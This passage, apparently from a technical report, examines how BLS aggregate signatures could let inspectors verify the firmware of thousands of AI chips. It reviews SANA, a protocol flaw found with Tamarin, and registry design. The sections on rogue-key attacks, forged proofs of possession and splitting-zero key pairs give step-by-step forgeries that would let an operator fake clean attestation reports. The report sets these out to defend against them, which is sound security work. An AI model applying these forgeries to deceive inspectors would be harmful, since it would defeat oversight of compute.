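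The verifier can identify the old version from the 48-byte hash if the chip maker has published that version's measurements. If the hash is unfamiliar, the verifier can request the 64 measurement records behind it, about 3,500 bytes in total, and check them against the hash.

SANA lists exceptions by public key. Its designers' formula gives 244 bytes for the signature, the public keys of the six deviating chips and their shared configuration. The formula allows 32 bytes per public key, which looks too low because SANA puts the keys in the larger of the two groups, where a compressed point on its curve takes 64 bytes.

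### How SANA runs a round

SANA adds another party, the network's owner, who sets up the devices and decides who may check them. The protocol assumes the owner is honest, which would be a poor assumption if the owner were the operator under inspection. A round has four steps.

1. The verifier asks the owner for permission. The owner sends a signed token with the list of approved configurations, a counter value and an expiry time, and also a signed copy of apk.
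2. The verifier sends the token and a fresh nonce to any aggregator, which passes them to its neighbours, and so on until they reach every device.
3. Each device checks the token and measures its own software. If the result is on the approved list, the device signs the hash of the list with the nonce and the counter. Otherwise it signs its own measurement with the nonce and the counter.
4. The aggregators add up the signatures on the way back, and the verifier checks the total.

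The tokens and counters stop strangers from wearing out small devices with repeated requests. They matter less in a data centre, but a data centre does benefit from having each device compute the hash from the approved list it received. If a dishonest operator added its own firmware to the list, the chips would sign a different hash, and their signatures would not match m_0.

The published protocol doesn't handle silent devices. The signature scheme accepts a list of them, but the verifier always leaves it empty, and aggregators have no way to report a silent device. In the example cluster, the keys of the four missing chips would stay in apk_0, and the check would fail for all ten thousand. An operator who expected an embarrassing result could hide it by unplugging a single chip.

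The aggregator can solve this by sending a list of missing chips, as in the 164-byte example. The verifier doesn't have to trust this list. If the list omits a chip that didn't sign, the check fails. If the aggregator lists a healthy chip and withholds its signature, the operator just has one more missing chip to explain.

Ambrosin and colleagues also sketch an extension for a different problem, which is that the verifier's work grows with the number of deviating devices. Aggregators add deviating signatures only up to a fixed number and drop the rest. The dropped signatures make the check fail, and the verifier infers that too many devices deviate. A network fault could cause the same failure, so they suggest keeping the deviating signatures in a separate aggregate that the verifier can still check. This proves that many devices deviate, but silent devices still make the check on the healthy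 ones fail.

### A million devices in 2.5 seconds

SANA's best-known result is an estimate, from a simulation based on measured timings, that it can attest a million devices in 2.5 seconds. Ambrosin and colleagues ran the cryptography on TyTAN, a security design for small embedded processors, and on a small rented Amazon server. Producing one signature took 2.2 seconds on TyTAN and 8 milliseconds on the server.

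One simulated network consisted entirely of low-end devices, with links of 250 kilobits per second. Another had links of 5 megabits per second and used faster machines to aggregate the signatures. Half of these machines were Raspberry Pi computers, 30% were Intel Galileo boards and 20% were rented servers. The 2.5 seconds must come from the faster network, because TyTAN needs 86 milliseconds to add one signature. If each aggregator serves four others, the tree needs about ten levels to reach a million devices, so the additions alone would take about 3.5 seconds, on top of the 2.2 seconds for signing.

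The estimate also leaves out adding up the public keys, which the owner does beforehand. At 0.33 milliseconds per key on the rented server, adding a million keys takes five and a half minutes, and adding ten thousand takes 3.3 seconds. A verifier that doesn't trust the owner has to add the keys itself, though only once for each set of keys.

SANA's implementation used BN254, the older pairing curve whose security the 2016 attack reduced to about 100 bits. A chip maker would have to use BLS12-381 or a stronger curve, so its points would be larger and its arithmetic slower than those SANA measured.

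### A gap in the protocol

SANA came with a security proof, but Hofmeier, Raguso and colleagues (2025) found in *One For All* that the protocol depends on an assumption its designers hadn't written down. They used Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols automatically. The user describes the protocol and a property it should have. In Tamarin's model, the attacker can read, block, alter and invent messages anywhere on the network, but can't break the cryptography itself. The program searches for an attack that violates the property or a proof that none exists, though it sometimes runs out of time or memory before finding either.

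Nobody had modelled aggregate signatures for such tools before, so Hofmeier and colleagues built six models. The strictest models allow only the behaviour a protocol designer would hope for. Others let the attacker register unusual keys, and some include rogue keys.

The unstated assumption was that each verifier knows in advance who the owner is. In SANA, verifiers and owners have certificates that connect their keys to their names, but the certificates need not show who is an owner and who is a verifier. The protocol also has a verifier prove its identity by signing a number that the owner sends, and the verifier signs whatever arrives. Together, these two features allow an attack on a verifier A with the unwitting help of two other verifiers, B and C:

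1. A asks for a token, and the attacker answers in place of the owner.
2. The attacker makes up a token and a false apk, which is simply C's public key. When B asks for a token of its own, the attacker sends B this material as the number to sign. The attacker needs two signatures from B, one for the token and one for the false apk.
3. A receives the token and the false apk with B's signatures and certificate. A doesn't know who the owner should be, so it accepts B as the owner.
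4. A sends out its nonce. The attacker composes the message that a healthy network would sign and gets C to sign it in the same way. The signature is valid under the false apk, and A concludes that every device is in order.

Neither the real owner nor any device takes part. The attack requires B and C to ask for tokens at convenient times. It also requires verifiers to sign with BLS, so that C's signature can pass as an aggregate. SANA's specification rules this out by requiring a different kind of signature for tokens. But Hofmeier and colleagues think programmers of small devices would probably ignore this and use one signature library for both purposes. SANA's designers told Hofmeier's group that they had assumed verifiers know the owner's identity.

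With that assumption added, Tamarin proved SANA's main security property in all six models: if an honest verifier accepts a result that includes an uncompromised device, that device reported the stated measurement during the round. The property held even in the models with rogue keys, because the honest owner sets up all the devices. When the researchers let the attacker add a rogue key to apk, forgery became possible again.

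A smaller remaining flaw is that the token doesn't name its intended verifier, so an attacker can pass it to a verifier the owner would have refused. Small changes to the signed messages would fix this.

Tamarin could handle only two or three devices before it ran out of resources. An attack found on three devices also works on ten thousand, but a proof for three doesn't rule out an attack that needs more. No public implementation of SANA exists, so the researchers couldn't try their attack on real software. The finding still applies directly to AI chips. Before the first round, the verifier has to know whose signature on the list of chip keys to accept, and no key in the system should sign an unlabelled number from someone else.

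### Why shared secret keys don't suit an outside inspector

Many protocols for attesting groups of devices avoid pairings by using message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag with the same key and checks that the two match. MACs are much faster than signatures, which matters for battery-powered sensors.

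SEDA, which Asokan and colleagues published in 2015, was the first of these protocols. As the SANA paper describes it, neighbouring devices check one another and pass the results up a tree. In its basic form, the verifier learns how many devices passed but not which ones failed. SEDA was faster than SANA in that paper's simulations, but it relies on every device that passes results up the tree. An attacker who physically breaks into one device may be able to hide the state of many others. An operator with ten thousand chips in its own building has plenty of opportunity to break into one.

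MACs can also be aggregated. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines the tags of many devices bit by bit with exclusive-or, producing one tag of the usual length. A cloud server that holds the devices' keys recomputes all the tags, combines them the same way and checks that the result matches the one it received. In simulations, 100,000 devices took 1.7 to 3.2 seconds, depending on the shape of the tree.

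ESAU shrinks only the tags. The devices send their messages to the server in full, so ten thousand 48-byte measurements would still take 480,000 bytes. Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that when the combined tag is wrong, the report that caused the failure is difficult to find.

In *CoRA* (Diop, Laurent and colleagues, 2020), each device multiplies the hash of its message by its secret key to produce a tag, and anyone can add the tags together. Each tag has the same form as a BLS signature, but CoRA uses an ordinary elliptic curve without a pairing, so the verifier has to repeat the multiplication with every device's secret key. Each device also attaches a proof that it used the right key. An outsider could check these proofs one by one, but they don't combine.

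Diop and colleagues chose this design partly because, they argue, SANA's verifier needs more pairings as the number of devices grows. SANA's formula doesn't support this, because the number of pairings depends on how many different messages the devices sign. It reaches the number of devices only if every device signs a different message.

In all these schemes, anyone who can check a tag can also forge it. If an inspector held the chips' keys and accused an operator of running forbidden firmware, the operator could say the inspector had fabricated the evidence, and a third country couldn't tell which of them was lying. If only the operator held the keys, it could forge a clean report for every chip. Shared keys work when the owner of the devices is also the one checking them, which is the situation CoRA was designed for. An outside inspector needs signatures that anyone can check but only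 the chip can make.

### Groups of chips in internet standards

*Attester Groups for Remote Attestation* (Labiod, Lamouchi and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, would extend the general framework for remote attestation to cover clusters. It proposes letting a verifier assess many similar devices together, under a shared group identifier. An earlier version (Labiod, Lamouchi and colleagues, 2024) gave aircraft and vehicles as examples, and the current one, from July 2026, adds AI computing clusters.

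In the AI example, a master node answers the verifier's challenge on behalf of the group. If all the chips come from one vendor, a central security module can store and sign the evidence for all of them, but Labiod and colleagues warn that a fault or break-in at that module would affect the whole group. An inspector would also have to trust the module to report accurately on every chip. If the chips come from several vendors, each chip signs its own evidence, and the master node bundles the signed evidence and sends it on.

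The draft doesn't specify how to combine the signatures. It leaves evidence collection and signing to implementers, and its security considerations section is still empty. The IETF working group's page, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*, lists the draft's status as "I-D Exists", which means only that someone has submitted it.

An optimistic aggregate signature would fit the proposal well. Each group could have its own apk, and the verifier would add or subtract one key when a chip joins or leaves. But Labiod and colleagues want groups to form and dissolve with the computing tasks they run. This suits a customer who cares only about the chips working on their job, though it would also let an operator under inspection move a deviating chip out of the group just before a check. An inspector would therefore have to take the group's membership from a registry that the operator can't change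 between rounds.

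## Rogue-key attacks and the defences against them

In a rogue-key attack, an operator registers one key of its own design and uses it to produce valid evidence for chips that never answered the verifier. This works because the two-pairing check uses only the sum of the public keys, and the operator can design its key to set that sum.

### Forging a signature for two chips

Suppose chip 1 is honest and has the public key pk_1 = x_1 P. The attacker looks up pk_1, picks a random number a, and registers the key

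pk* = aP − pk_1

When the verifier adds the two keys, pk_1 cancels and the sum is aP. The attacker knows a, so it can sign any message m under the sum by computing σ = aH(m). The verifier accepts this as a multi-signature by both parties:

e(P, σ) = e(P, aH(m)) = e(aP, H(m)) = e(pk_1 + pk*, H(m))

Chip 1 has never seen m.

The attacker knows neither the secret key x_1 nor the secret key for pk*, which is a − x_1. If it knew a − x_1, it could subtract that from a to get x_1. The attacker therefore couldn't produce either signature if a verifier asked for them separately. But the aggregate check only tests whether σ matches the sum of the secret keys, which is x_1 + (a − x_1) = a, and the attacker knows a.

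### One key for the whole cluster

In the example cluster, the operator can wait until 9,999 chips have registered and then submit

pk* = aP − (pk_1 + … + pk_9,999)

This takes about ten thousand point additions and one multiplication. The cluster's aggregate public key is now aP. In every later round, the operator can compute aH(m_0) on a laptop and convince the verifier that all 10,000 chips are in an approved state, even if they are all switched off.

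The toy cluster shows the same thing with two honest chips, whose public keys are 3 and 5. The attacker picks a = 10 and registers 10 − 3 − 5 = 2. The three keys add up to 10. If H(m_0) is 4, the forged signature is 10 × 4 = 40, which is 7 modulo 11. The left side of the check is 2^7 and the right side is 2^40, and both equal 13 modulo 23.

This forgery only works if the operator claims that every chip signed. If it lists chip 7 as silent, the verifier subtracts pk_7, and the operator doesn't know the secret key for aP − pk_7. A round with no failures might look suspicious in a cluster where a few chips usually fail, but the operator can avoid this by forging for fewer chips. If it wants 500 chips for forbidden work, it can build pk* from those 500 keys only. The other 9,499 chips sign as usual, and the operator adds aH(m_0) to the sum of their signatures. It can then report any failures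 among the 9,499 truthfully.

A chip maker that certifies only keys generated inside its own chips would never certify pk*. The attack becomes realistic if the registry accepts keys from the operator, for example as replacements after a firmware update, without testing whether anyone knows the matching secret keys.

### Making every message different

A rogue key cancels an honest key only if both belong to the same message. Suppose the attacker claims that chip 1 signed m_1 and that the holder of pk* signed m_2. The aggregate that would pass is

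x_1 H(m_1) + (a − x_1) H(m_2) = aH(m_2) + x_1 (H(m_1) − H(m_2))

If the messages are equal, the last term vanishes and the attacker can compute the rest; otherwise, the attacker would need chip 1's secret key.

Two of the three defences in the draft specification by Boneh and colleagues rely on every signed message being different. In the basic scheme, the verifier rejects any aggregate in which two messages are the same. Chips could therefore not share a default message, and each would have to sign something unique. In the message-augmentation scheme, each chip puts its own public key in front of the message and signs the two together, so the signed texts differ even when chips report identical states.

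The security proof for different messages turns a successful forger into a program that solves the Diffie–Hellman problem. The program runs the forger in a simulation and chooses the hash points itself. It puts the problem instance in the hash of the honest chip's message and makes every other hash a known multiple of the base point. It can then compute the forger's share of the aggregate from the forger's public keys and subtract it. This leaves the honest chip's signature on a message that the chip never signed, which solves the problem. If the forger's keys signed the same message as the honest chip, the program couldn't separate the two shares.

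Neither scheme can use the two-pairing check. In the example cluster, 9,996 chips send valid signatures, so the verifier must compute 9,997 pairings instead of three and hash 9,996 different texts to curve points.

### Proof of possession

The draft's third defence keeps the fast check and moves the work to registration. Each chip signs its own public key once, producing the proof

π = xH'(pk)

Here H' is a second hash function, which the chip uses only for this purpose. Whoever checks the registration accepts the key if e(P, π) = e(pk, H'(pk)). To register a rogue key, the attacker would need

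(a − x_1) H'(pk*) = aH'(pk*) − x_1 H'(pk*)

It can compute the first term but not the second, because the second would be chip 1's proof for somebody else's key, and chip 1 only makes a proof for its own.

For ten thousand chips, the proofs take up 960,000 bytes and checking them takes 20,000 pairings. The registry can store the results, so the work only has to be repeated when the keys change. Skipping it is dangerous because, as Boneh and colleagues warn, the fast check offers "no security against aggregate signature forgery" if even one key in the sum lacks a valid proof.

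Proof of possession was common practice long before anyone had shown that it stops rogue keys. Boldyreva's security proof assumed that attackers hand over their secret keys when they register. Certificate authorities have never demanded that, and the common standards only require an applicant to sign the certificate request. *The Power of Proofs-of-Possession* (Ristenpart and Yilek, 2007) showed that this standard form of proof fails for BLS multi-signatures but becomes secure if it uses a separate hash function.

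Their argument again builds a program that solves the Diffie–Hellman problem with a forger's help. The program receives xP and a point h, and has to find xh. It presents xP to the forger as the honest chip's public key. It also arranges the hashes so that H(m) = h + cQ for the message m that the forger will attack, and H'(pk_i) = h + b_i Q for each key the forger registers. The program knows c and every b_i. If the forger's secret keys are y_1 to y_d, its forgery and its proofs of possession are

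σ = (x + y_1 + … + y_d)(h + cQ)

π_i = y_i (h + b_i Q)

The program subtracts all the proofs from the forgery:

σ − π_1 − … − π_d = xh + cxQ + (c − b_1) y_1 Q + … + (c − b_d) y_d Q

Every y_i h term has cancelled. The program can compute all the remaining terms except xh from the public keys, so it subtracts them to get xh. It does this without the forger's secret keys, which is why a simple signature suffices at registration.

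The guarantee is somewhat weaker because the program has to guess which message the forger will attack. The forger's chance of success is at most about 2.7(q + 1) times the chance of solving the Diffie–Hellman problem, where q is the number of signatures the forger has seen. For a chip that signs every hour for a year, this factor is about 24,000, regardless of the cluster's size. The corresponding factor for aggregates of different messages was 51,000 in a cluster of ten thousand chips.

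One step of the proof must convert xP into xQ, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this on BLS12-381. The proof for that curve therefore requires the stronger assumption that the Diffie–Hellman problem would stay hard even for someone who could make the conversion.

### Why the proof needs its own hash

Suppose the chips used the same hash H for proofs and for ordinary messages. Ristenpart and Yilek show that the attacker could then register a rogue key in three steps:

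1. It computes pk* = aP − pk_1, as before.
2. It asks chip 1 to sign an ordinary message that happens to consist of the bytes of pk*. Chip 1 returns x_1 H(pk*).
3. It subtracts this from aH(pk*). The result is (a − x_1) H(pk*), a valid proof of possession for pk*.

A random challenge doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward the registrar's fresh number to chip 1 for signing and continue in the same way. Against a whole cluster, the attacker needs an aggregate signature on the proof's text from all the chips whose keys it wants to cancel, and the cluster is designed to produce aggregate signatures. The security auditor Zellic (2025) described this version of the attack when explaining how participants register BLS keys with EigenDA, a blockchain data service.

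Designers can make one hash function do the job of two by adding a fixed label, called a domain separation tag, to everything they hash. The draft recommends tags that begin with "BLS_SIG_" for signatures and "BLS_POP_" for proofs. A chip's signature on a challenge then can't be used as a proof. This only works if the chip's firmware sets the tag, because an operator who could choose it could ask the chip for a proof directly.

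Zellic also warns against using one multi-signature to register several keys at once, which an operator with ten thousand keys might do to save space. If all the keys sign the same registration text, the combined signature proves only knowledge of the sum of the secret keys. The operator could include a rogue key K together with bP − K. These two keys sum to bP, so the operator could pass the check knowing only b.

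### Hashed coefficients

Boneh, Drijvers and Neven (2018), in *BLS Multi-Signatures With Public-Key Aggregation*, described a defence that allows a common message and needs no proof at registration. It multiplies each key by a number that the attacker can't predict when choosing a key. A hash of the complete list of signers' keys produces a coefficient t_i between 1 and 2^128 for each signer. The aggregator and the verifier then compute weighted sums instead of plain ones:

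σ = t_1 σ_1 + … + t_n σ_n

apk = t_1 pk_1 + … + t_n pk_n

The check is still e(P, σ) = e(apk, H(m)), which takes two pairings. The chips sign as before and don't need the coefficients.

To cancel pk_1 now, the attacker would have to satisfy t_1 pk_1 + t* pk* = aP by choosing pk* = (aP − t_1 pk_1) / t*. But both coefficients come from a hash of a list that contains pk*, so putting this new key in the list changes them, and the key no longer satisfies the equation. The same approach protects MuSig, a multi-signature scheme for ordinary elliptic curves.

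The security proof runs the forger twice. In the first run, the forger asks for the coefficients of its list and later produces a forgery σ. The program then rewinds the forger to the moment it asked, changes only the honest chip's coefficient from t_1 to t_1', and gets a second forgery σ'. If both are on the same message, the attacker's keys contribute the same amount to each, so

σ − σ' = (t_1 − t_1') x_1 H(m)

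Dividing by t_1 − t_1' gives the honest chip's signature on m. If the two messages differ, the program can first rescale one forgery, because it set the hash points with a known relation between them.

The proof needs the forger to succeed twice, which makes its guarantee much weaker than the one for proof of possession. A forger that succeeds once with probability ε succeeds twice with probability about ε². If nobody could solve the Diffie–Hellman problem with probability above 2^−100, this part of the proof would still allow forgeries with probability 2^−50. Further factors in the bound depend on how many hashes the forger computes and how many signatures it sees. As with the other proofs, nobody has published an attack that exploits this gap.

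This defence requires the verifier to multiply each signer's key, and the aggregator each signature, by a 128-bit number. The simplest method takes about 190 point doublings and additions per multiplication, whereas a plain sum needs one addition per key. Faster methods can compute many multiplications together, and the verifier can reuse apk as long as the signer set stays the same.

In a large cluster, however, the signer set rarely stays the same. If one chip fails, the signer list changes, and so does every other chip's coefficient. The aggregator can't add up the signatures of a server or a rack until it knows which chips across the cluster have answered, so it has to keep thousands of separate signatures until the deadline. The verifier also can't use an optimistic aggregate, which requires subtracting the exceptions from a stored sum of all registered keys.

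A designer can avoid this by computing the coefficients once, from the full registry, and reusing them for whichever chips answer. But an operator that can register many keys of its own design could search for a subset in which the coefficients cancel an honest key. The safety of this version depends on how hard that search is, so it needs a separate proof and a limit on the number of keys.

In *Compact Multi-signatures for Smaller Blockchains*, Boneh, Drijvers and Neven (2018) present hashed coefficients mainly as a way to shrink the Bitcoin blockchain, where strangers constantly create keys and nobody controls registration. They also point out that their schemes can use proofs of possession instead, with plain sums and tighter security proofs. They suggest this for a fairly stable set of signers whose keys can be checked once and then used in any combination. An AI cluster fits that description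 well. The draft specification doesn't include hashed coefficients.

### Two keys that cancel each other

Even with proof of possession, two ordinary public keys can together have the same effect as a single key equal to the zero point O. Nguyen (2021), in *0*, found this while looking for bugs in four BLS libraries. One of them, Ethereum's py_ecc, tried to reject O as a public key by comparing the key's bytes with the standard encoding of O, but other bytes also decoded to O and got through. After the programmers fixed this bug, Nguyen realised that a pair of keys could have the same effect.

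The attacker picks a number x and registers both xP and −xP. Neither is O, and the attacker knows both secret keys, so it can make a genuine proof of possession for each. On any message, the two signatures are xH(m) and −xH(m), which add up to O. In the toy cluster, the keys 4 and 7 are such a pair. If H(m) is 4, their signatures are 5 and 6, and if H(m) is 2, they are 8 and 3. Both pairs of signatures add up to 11, which is zero modulo 11.

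Nguyen calls this a "splitting zero" attack. If an honest chip signs m_3 and nobody signs anything else, its signature is also a valid aggregate for three signers, in which the honest chip signed m_3 and the other two signed m. This holds for every message m, so the attacker can later change which message the other two supposedly signed.

The usual definition of security doesn't count this as a forgery, because the only false claims are about the attacker's own keys. Hofmeier and colleagues reproduced the distinction with their Tamarin models, where giving the attacker such keys left honest signers protected but meant that the same aggregate could verify with two different sets of messages. Nguyen argues that the definition is too weak for aggregates, because the verifier never sees the individual signatures and people told that an aggregate is valid will expect every listed signer to have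 signed.

The draft's rule against keys that add up to O catches such a pair only if no other chip is listed with the same message. A registry can easily find pairs, because xP and −xP have the same first coordinate and their compressed forms differ by one bit. But three or more keys can also add up to O, and the attacker can create the last of them long after the others. Nguyen notes that finding such a set among many keys is a hard problem.

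For attestation, the danger is small if the chips generate their keys at random and keep them secret, because two such keys will almost never cancel. A corrupt chip maker could build two chips with opposite keys, which would let the operator list both as healthy while they were switched off, without knowing either secret key, but such a maker could just as easily give the operator the keys.

The trick matters more when several governments compare evidence. The operator can tell one government that the two chips signed m_0, another that they run old firmware like the six deviating chips, and a third that they were silent. The same 96-byte signature passes all three checks because adding or removing the pair does not change any of the sums. Governments that compare only the signature would wrongly conclude that they hold the same evidence. To prevent this, they should compare a hash of everything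 they received, including the lists of chips and messages.

Putting the public key into each message stops the cancellation because the two keys then sign different messages. Hashed coefficients stop it by giving the two signatures different weights. In a cluster with a stable registry and a default message, neither method's advantage seems large enough to outweigh the convenience of proof of possession.

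| Defence | Pairings if all 10,000 chips are in the same state | Work at registration | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Check that each key is a valid point | One rogue key can attest the whole cluster |
| Reject repeated messages | 10,001, with a unique message from each chip | Check that each key is a valid point | No default message |
| Public key in each message | 10,001 | Check that each key is a valid point | Slow verification |
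| Proof of possession | 2 | Also check one proof per key, with 20,000 pairings in total | One unchecked key reopens the attack, and keys with a common owner can cancel |
| Hashed coefficients | 2, plus 10,000 multiplications for each new signer set | Check that each key is a valid point | Aggregation has to wait for the final signer set, and the security proof is looser |

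## Registering and certifying the keys of thousands of chips

A proof of possession shows that somebody knows the secret key behind a public key, but not that the secret key is inside a chip. An operator could create a key pair on a laptop, prove possession of the secret key, and register the public key as that of chip 4,217. The laptop could then sign the default message in every round while the real chip did forbidden work or sat in another country. The verifier therefore needs a list that ties each key to one genuine chip, and must know who can change that list.

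### The life of one key

A BLS key for a chip could go through five stages:

1. **Generation.** The chip derives its secret key x from the secret fused into its silicon and the measurements of its firmware, and computes pk = xP. The secret key never leaves the chip. When Ambrosin and colleagues tested SANA on the TyTAN processor, they set its memory protection so that only the signing code could read the key.
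2. **Certification.** A certificate states that pk belongs to the chip with a particular serial number. The chip's device key can sign this certificate, and the maker's certificates vouch for the device key.
3. **Proof of possession.** The chip sends its proof π, and the registry's keeper checks it.
4. **Registration.** The keeper confirms that neither the chip nor the key is already on the list, gives the chip a number, and changes the aggregate public key from apk to apk + pk.
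5. **Removal.** When the operator replaces the chip, the keeper changes apk to apk − pk_old + pk_new. If the chip's secret key has leaked and there is no replacement, the keeper only subtracts.

When a chip is replaced, updating the sum of the public keys takes one subtraction and one addition, however large the cluster is. In the toy cluster, the public keys 3, 5 and 7 add up to 4 modulo 11. If a chip with key 9 replaces the one with key 5, the new sum is 4 − 5 + 9 = 8. Adding 3, 9 and 7 from scratch gives 19, which is also 8 modulo 11.

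Ambrosin and colleagues consider an attacker who uses the same arithmetic to replace a chip's key inside apk with their own, and can then sign anything in that chip's name. In SANA, the owner guards against this by signing apk together with a fresh number from the verifier. The signature stops outsiders, but anyone allowed to update the list can still make the swap.

Each round must also use one fixed version of the list. Otherwise an operator could wait for the chips' answers and then choose whichever of yesterday's and today's lists leaves out a deviating chip. The verifier can prevent this by publishing a hash of the list with the nonce, and the chips can include that hash in m_0. Anyone who checks the stored evidence years later will then know which list it refers to. Old versions take up little space, because each replacement adds only a 48-byte key, a two-byte chip number and the new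 chip's certificates.

### Costs at registration and costs per round

Most of the work happens once. An H100's chain has five certificates, but chips of the same model should share the upper ones. Only the device and attestation certificates are specific to one chip. Adding a certificate for each BLS key makes three chip-specific certificates, so the keeper of a 10,000-chip registry checks about 30,000 signatures on these, plus a few on the shared certificates.

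On the small rented server in the SANA experiments, a pairing took 7.67 milliseconds and hashing a message to a curve point took 3.39. As a rough estimate from those timings, checking 10,000 proofs of possession would take about three minutes, and adding up the keys another 3.3 seconds. A round in the example cluster, with three pairings, two hashes and ten additions or subtractions of keys, would take about 33 milliseconds. All of these operations would take longer on BLS12-381 than on SANA's curve.

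If the keys depend on the firmware, every update of the whole cluster produces 10,000 new keys to register. Deriving x from the fused secret alone would avoid this, because each chip would keep the same key for life. But then a flaw in any firmware version could leak a key that stays valid after the operator installs the corrected version. Keys that depend on the firmware also protect against rollback, because a chip that returns to an old version gets back its old key, which the keeper has already removed from apk. These benefits seem well worth three minutes of computing per update.

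### False, duplicate and missing entries

A false entry is a key that no chip holds, such as the laptop's. It would be most useful to an operator that has sold or moved a chip and needs something to answer in the chip's place. Proofs of possession don't detect false entries, so the defence is the maker's certificate.

A duplicate entry lists one chip's key under two numbers. The proof of possession is valid both times, so the aggregator can add the chip's signature twice. Suppose the toy registry contains the keys 3, 5 and 5, which add up to 13, or 2 modulo 11. With H(m_0) = 4, the two real chips produce the signatures 1 and 9. Counting the 9 twice gives 19, which is 8 modulo 11. The check passes because its left side is 2^8 and its right side is e(2, 4), which is also 2^8. The verifier concludes that three chips signed, although only two exist.

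The keeper can find duplicates by comparing keys. An operator can't disguise a duplicate by registering a multiple of the key, such as 2pk, because the proof for 2pk would require the chip to sign a text it never signs. Duplicates are harder to find across registries. If two clusters have separate registries, one physical chip could attest for both, and the keepers would have to compare their lists to notice.

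Checking the listed keys cannot reveal a chip that nobody registered. To find an unregistered chip, the verifier needs other evidence, such as the maker's production and sales records or a visit to the building.

### Who should keep the registry

SANA leaves the registry to the network's owner, who certifies each device's key and signs apk. Both the protocol and the later Tamarin analysis assume that the owner is honest. If the operator under inspection had this role, it could register ten thousand keys generated on a laptop and sign their sum.

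The chip maker is a more natural choice because it knows which chips it produced. It could still certify a key that belongs to no chip, and so could anyone who stole its signing key or had the legal power to compel it. A government may distrust a maker based in a rival country. The maker and the operator can also be the same company, as with Google's AI chips in Google's data centres.

A verifier that keeps the list of keys itself doesn't have to trust anyone else's records, but it could then frame the operator. It could list a key of its own as chip 7's and use it to sign a report of forbidden firmware. The operator can refute this accusation if it has chip 7's certificate, which contains a different key. The certificates therefore have to stay with the list, so that either side can show them to a third country.

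A public append-only log is a list that anyone can read and that its keeper can only add to. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose improperly issued website certificates. The keeper arranges the entries in a hash tree and publishes the root. It can then prove that a given key is in the log, and that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. Removing a chip means adding a later entry that cancels the earlier one. The keeper could still show different logs to different governments, so they should compare roots. Comparing apk isn't enough, because an operator that can choose several keys can make two different lists with the same sum.

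A log makes false entries permanent and visible, though it doesn't prevent them. If a maker certifies a laptop's key for chip 4,217, an inspector can later visit the building, challenge that chip directly, and find that it holds a different key.

| Keeper of the registry | Who could insert a false key | Who could list one key for two chips | How others could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Operator | Operator | They couldn't, if they receive only apk |
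| Chip maker | Maker, or anyone who controls its signing key | Maker | By inspecting chips and comparing the full list |
| Verifier | Verifier, but without a certificate from the maker | Verifier | From the operator's copies of the certificates |
| Public log | Maker, or anyone who controls its signing key | The log's keeper, if no reader looks for repeats | By reading the log and inspecting chips |

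These roles can be combined. The maker can issue the certificates and enter them in a log, and each government can build its own list from the log and compute apk itself. Anyone reading the log would learn how many chips a cluster has and how often they fail, so an operator might insist that only the parties to an agreement can read it.

Identity-based signatures remove the need for a registry. In *Device Identification and Personal Data Attestation in Networks*, Gritti, Önen and colleagues use a device's identity as its public key, so nobody needs a certificate to link the two. A trusted third party uses a master secret to compute a private key for the network, and the network uses that key to compute each device's signing key. The third party and the network can therefore both sign on behalf of any device. In an AI cluster, the operator would probably hold the network's private key. A false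 registry entry leaves a trace, but a signature made with the master secret looks the same as the chip's own.

The devices in this scheme also sign one after another, because each signature builds on the previous one. Even at ten milliseconds per chip, ten thousand chips would take 100 seconds.

### What an extracted key allows

An operator that extracts a chip's BLS key can sign any report as that chip, including m_0 in every later round, until somebody revokes the key. The verifier can't detect this from the signatures, because the forged signature is byte-for-byte the same as the one the honest chip would have sent.

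The thief can also sign for past rounds, whose nonces are no longer secret. Old evidence is therefore convincing only if someone can show that it existed before the key leaked. A verifier could make this possible by recording a hash of each round's evidence in the public log.

The key doesn't help the operator sign for any other chip, so to hide 500 chips, it has to extract 500 keys.

How long the theft remains useful depends on which secret the operator obtained. A BLS key derived from firmware stops working after the next update and registration. If the operator has the fused secret, it can derive the new keys too, and the only remedy is to permanently remove the chip from the registry. With the device key, the operator could certify any BLS key it chose. But if the registry allows only one current key per serial number, the operator can still fake only one chip for each chip it breaks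 into.

### No standard attestation hardware offers BLS

Data-centre chips attest mainly through SPDM, and the standard has no BLS option. Version 1.4, which DMTF published in May 2025, lists 27 signature options, covering RSA, ECDSA, the Chinese standard SM2, EdDSA, and the post-quantum schemes ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. DMTF's reference software, *libspdm*, supports versions up to 1.4. NVIDIA's GPUs use messages from version 1.1.

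SPDM has a field for additional algorithms. DMTF defines none for it, but another standards body could assign BLS a number there. A chip could also hold both BLS and ECDSA keys. According to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025), a device may support several signing algorithms, each with its own bank of up to eight certificate slots. But the two sides agree on a single signature algorithm for each connection, so the verifier would have to open a separate connection for BLS.

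Even then, the two-pairing check wouldn't work on the signatures, because each chip would still add its own random value to every response. A default message would require a new type of request, with a fixed format and label to replace the protection the random value gives.

Other standards are no further along. *Module signing and post-quantum crypto public key algorithms*, a message on the Linux kernel mailing list, lists RSA and ECDSA as the required baseline for authenticating devices on PCIe, which connects a server to its GPUs. Caliptra, an open design for the security block inside data-centre chips, uses ECDSA on P-384, and its second generation adds ML-DSA.

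The trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip found in most computers, comes closer. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023) includes two curves that support pairings, BN P256 and BN P638, but not BLS12-381. TPMs use such curves for anonymous attestation, which uses a different kind of signature. BN P256 belongs to the same family as the BN254 curve in SANA and is vulnerable to the same attack. The industry has since turned its attention to quantum computers, and the Trusted Computing Group has added the post-quantum algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA to the TPM specification.

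### A BLS key in firmware

A maker can add BLS to existing chips by putting the key in firmware and using the hardware's ECDSA key to certify it:

1. The chip starts up, measures its firmware, and derives its usual ECDSA attestation key.
2. The firmware derives a BLS key pair from a secret that depends on those measurements, and makes a proof of possession.
3. The verifier requests an ordinary attestation report. The firmware puts pk and π, 144 bytes in total, into the report's free-form field, which has room for them.
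4. The chip signs the whole report with its ECDSA key. The report now serves as a certificate that connects pk with the chip and its measured firmware.
5. In later rounds, the chip signs m_0 with the BLS key, and the verifier doesn't need another ECDSA report.

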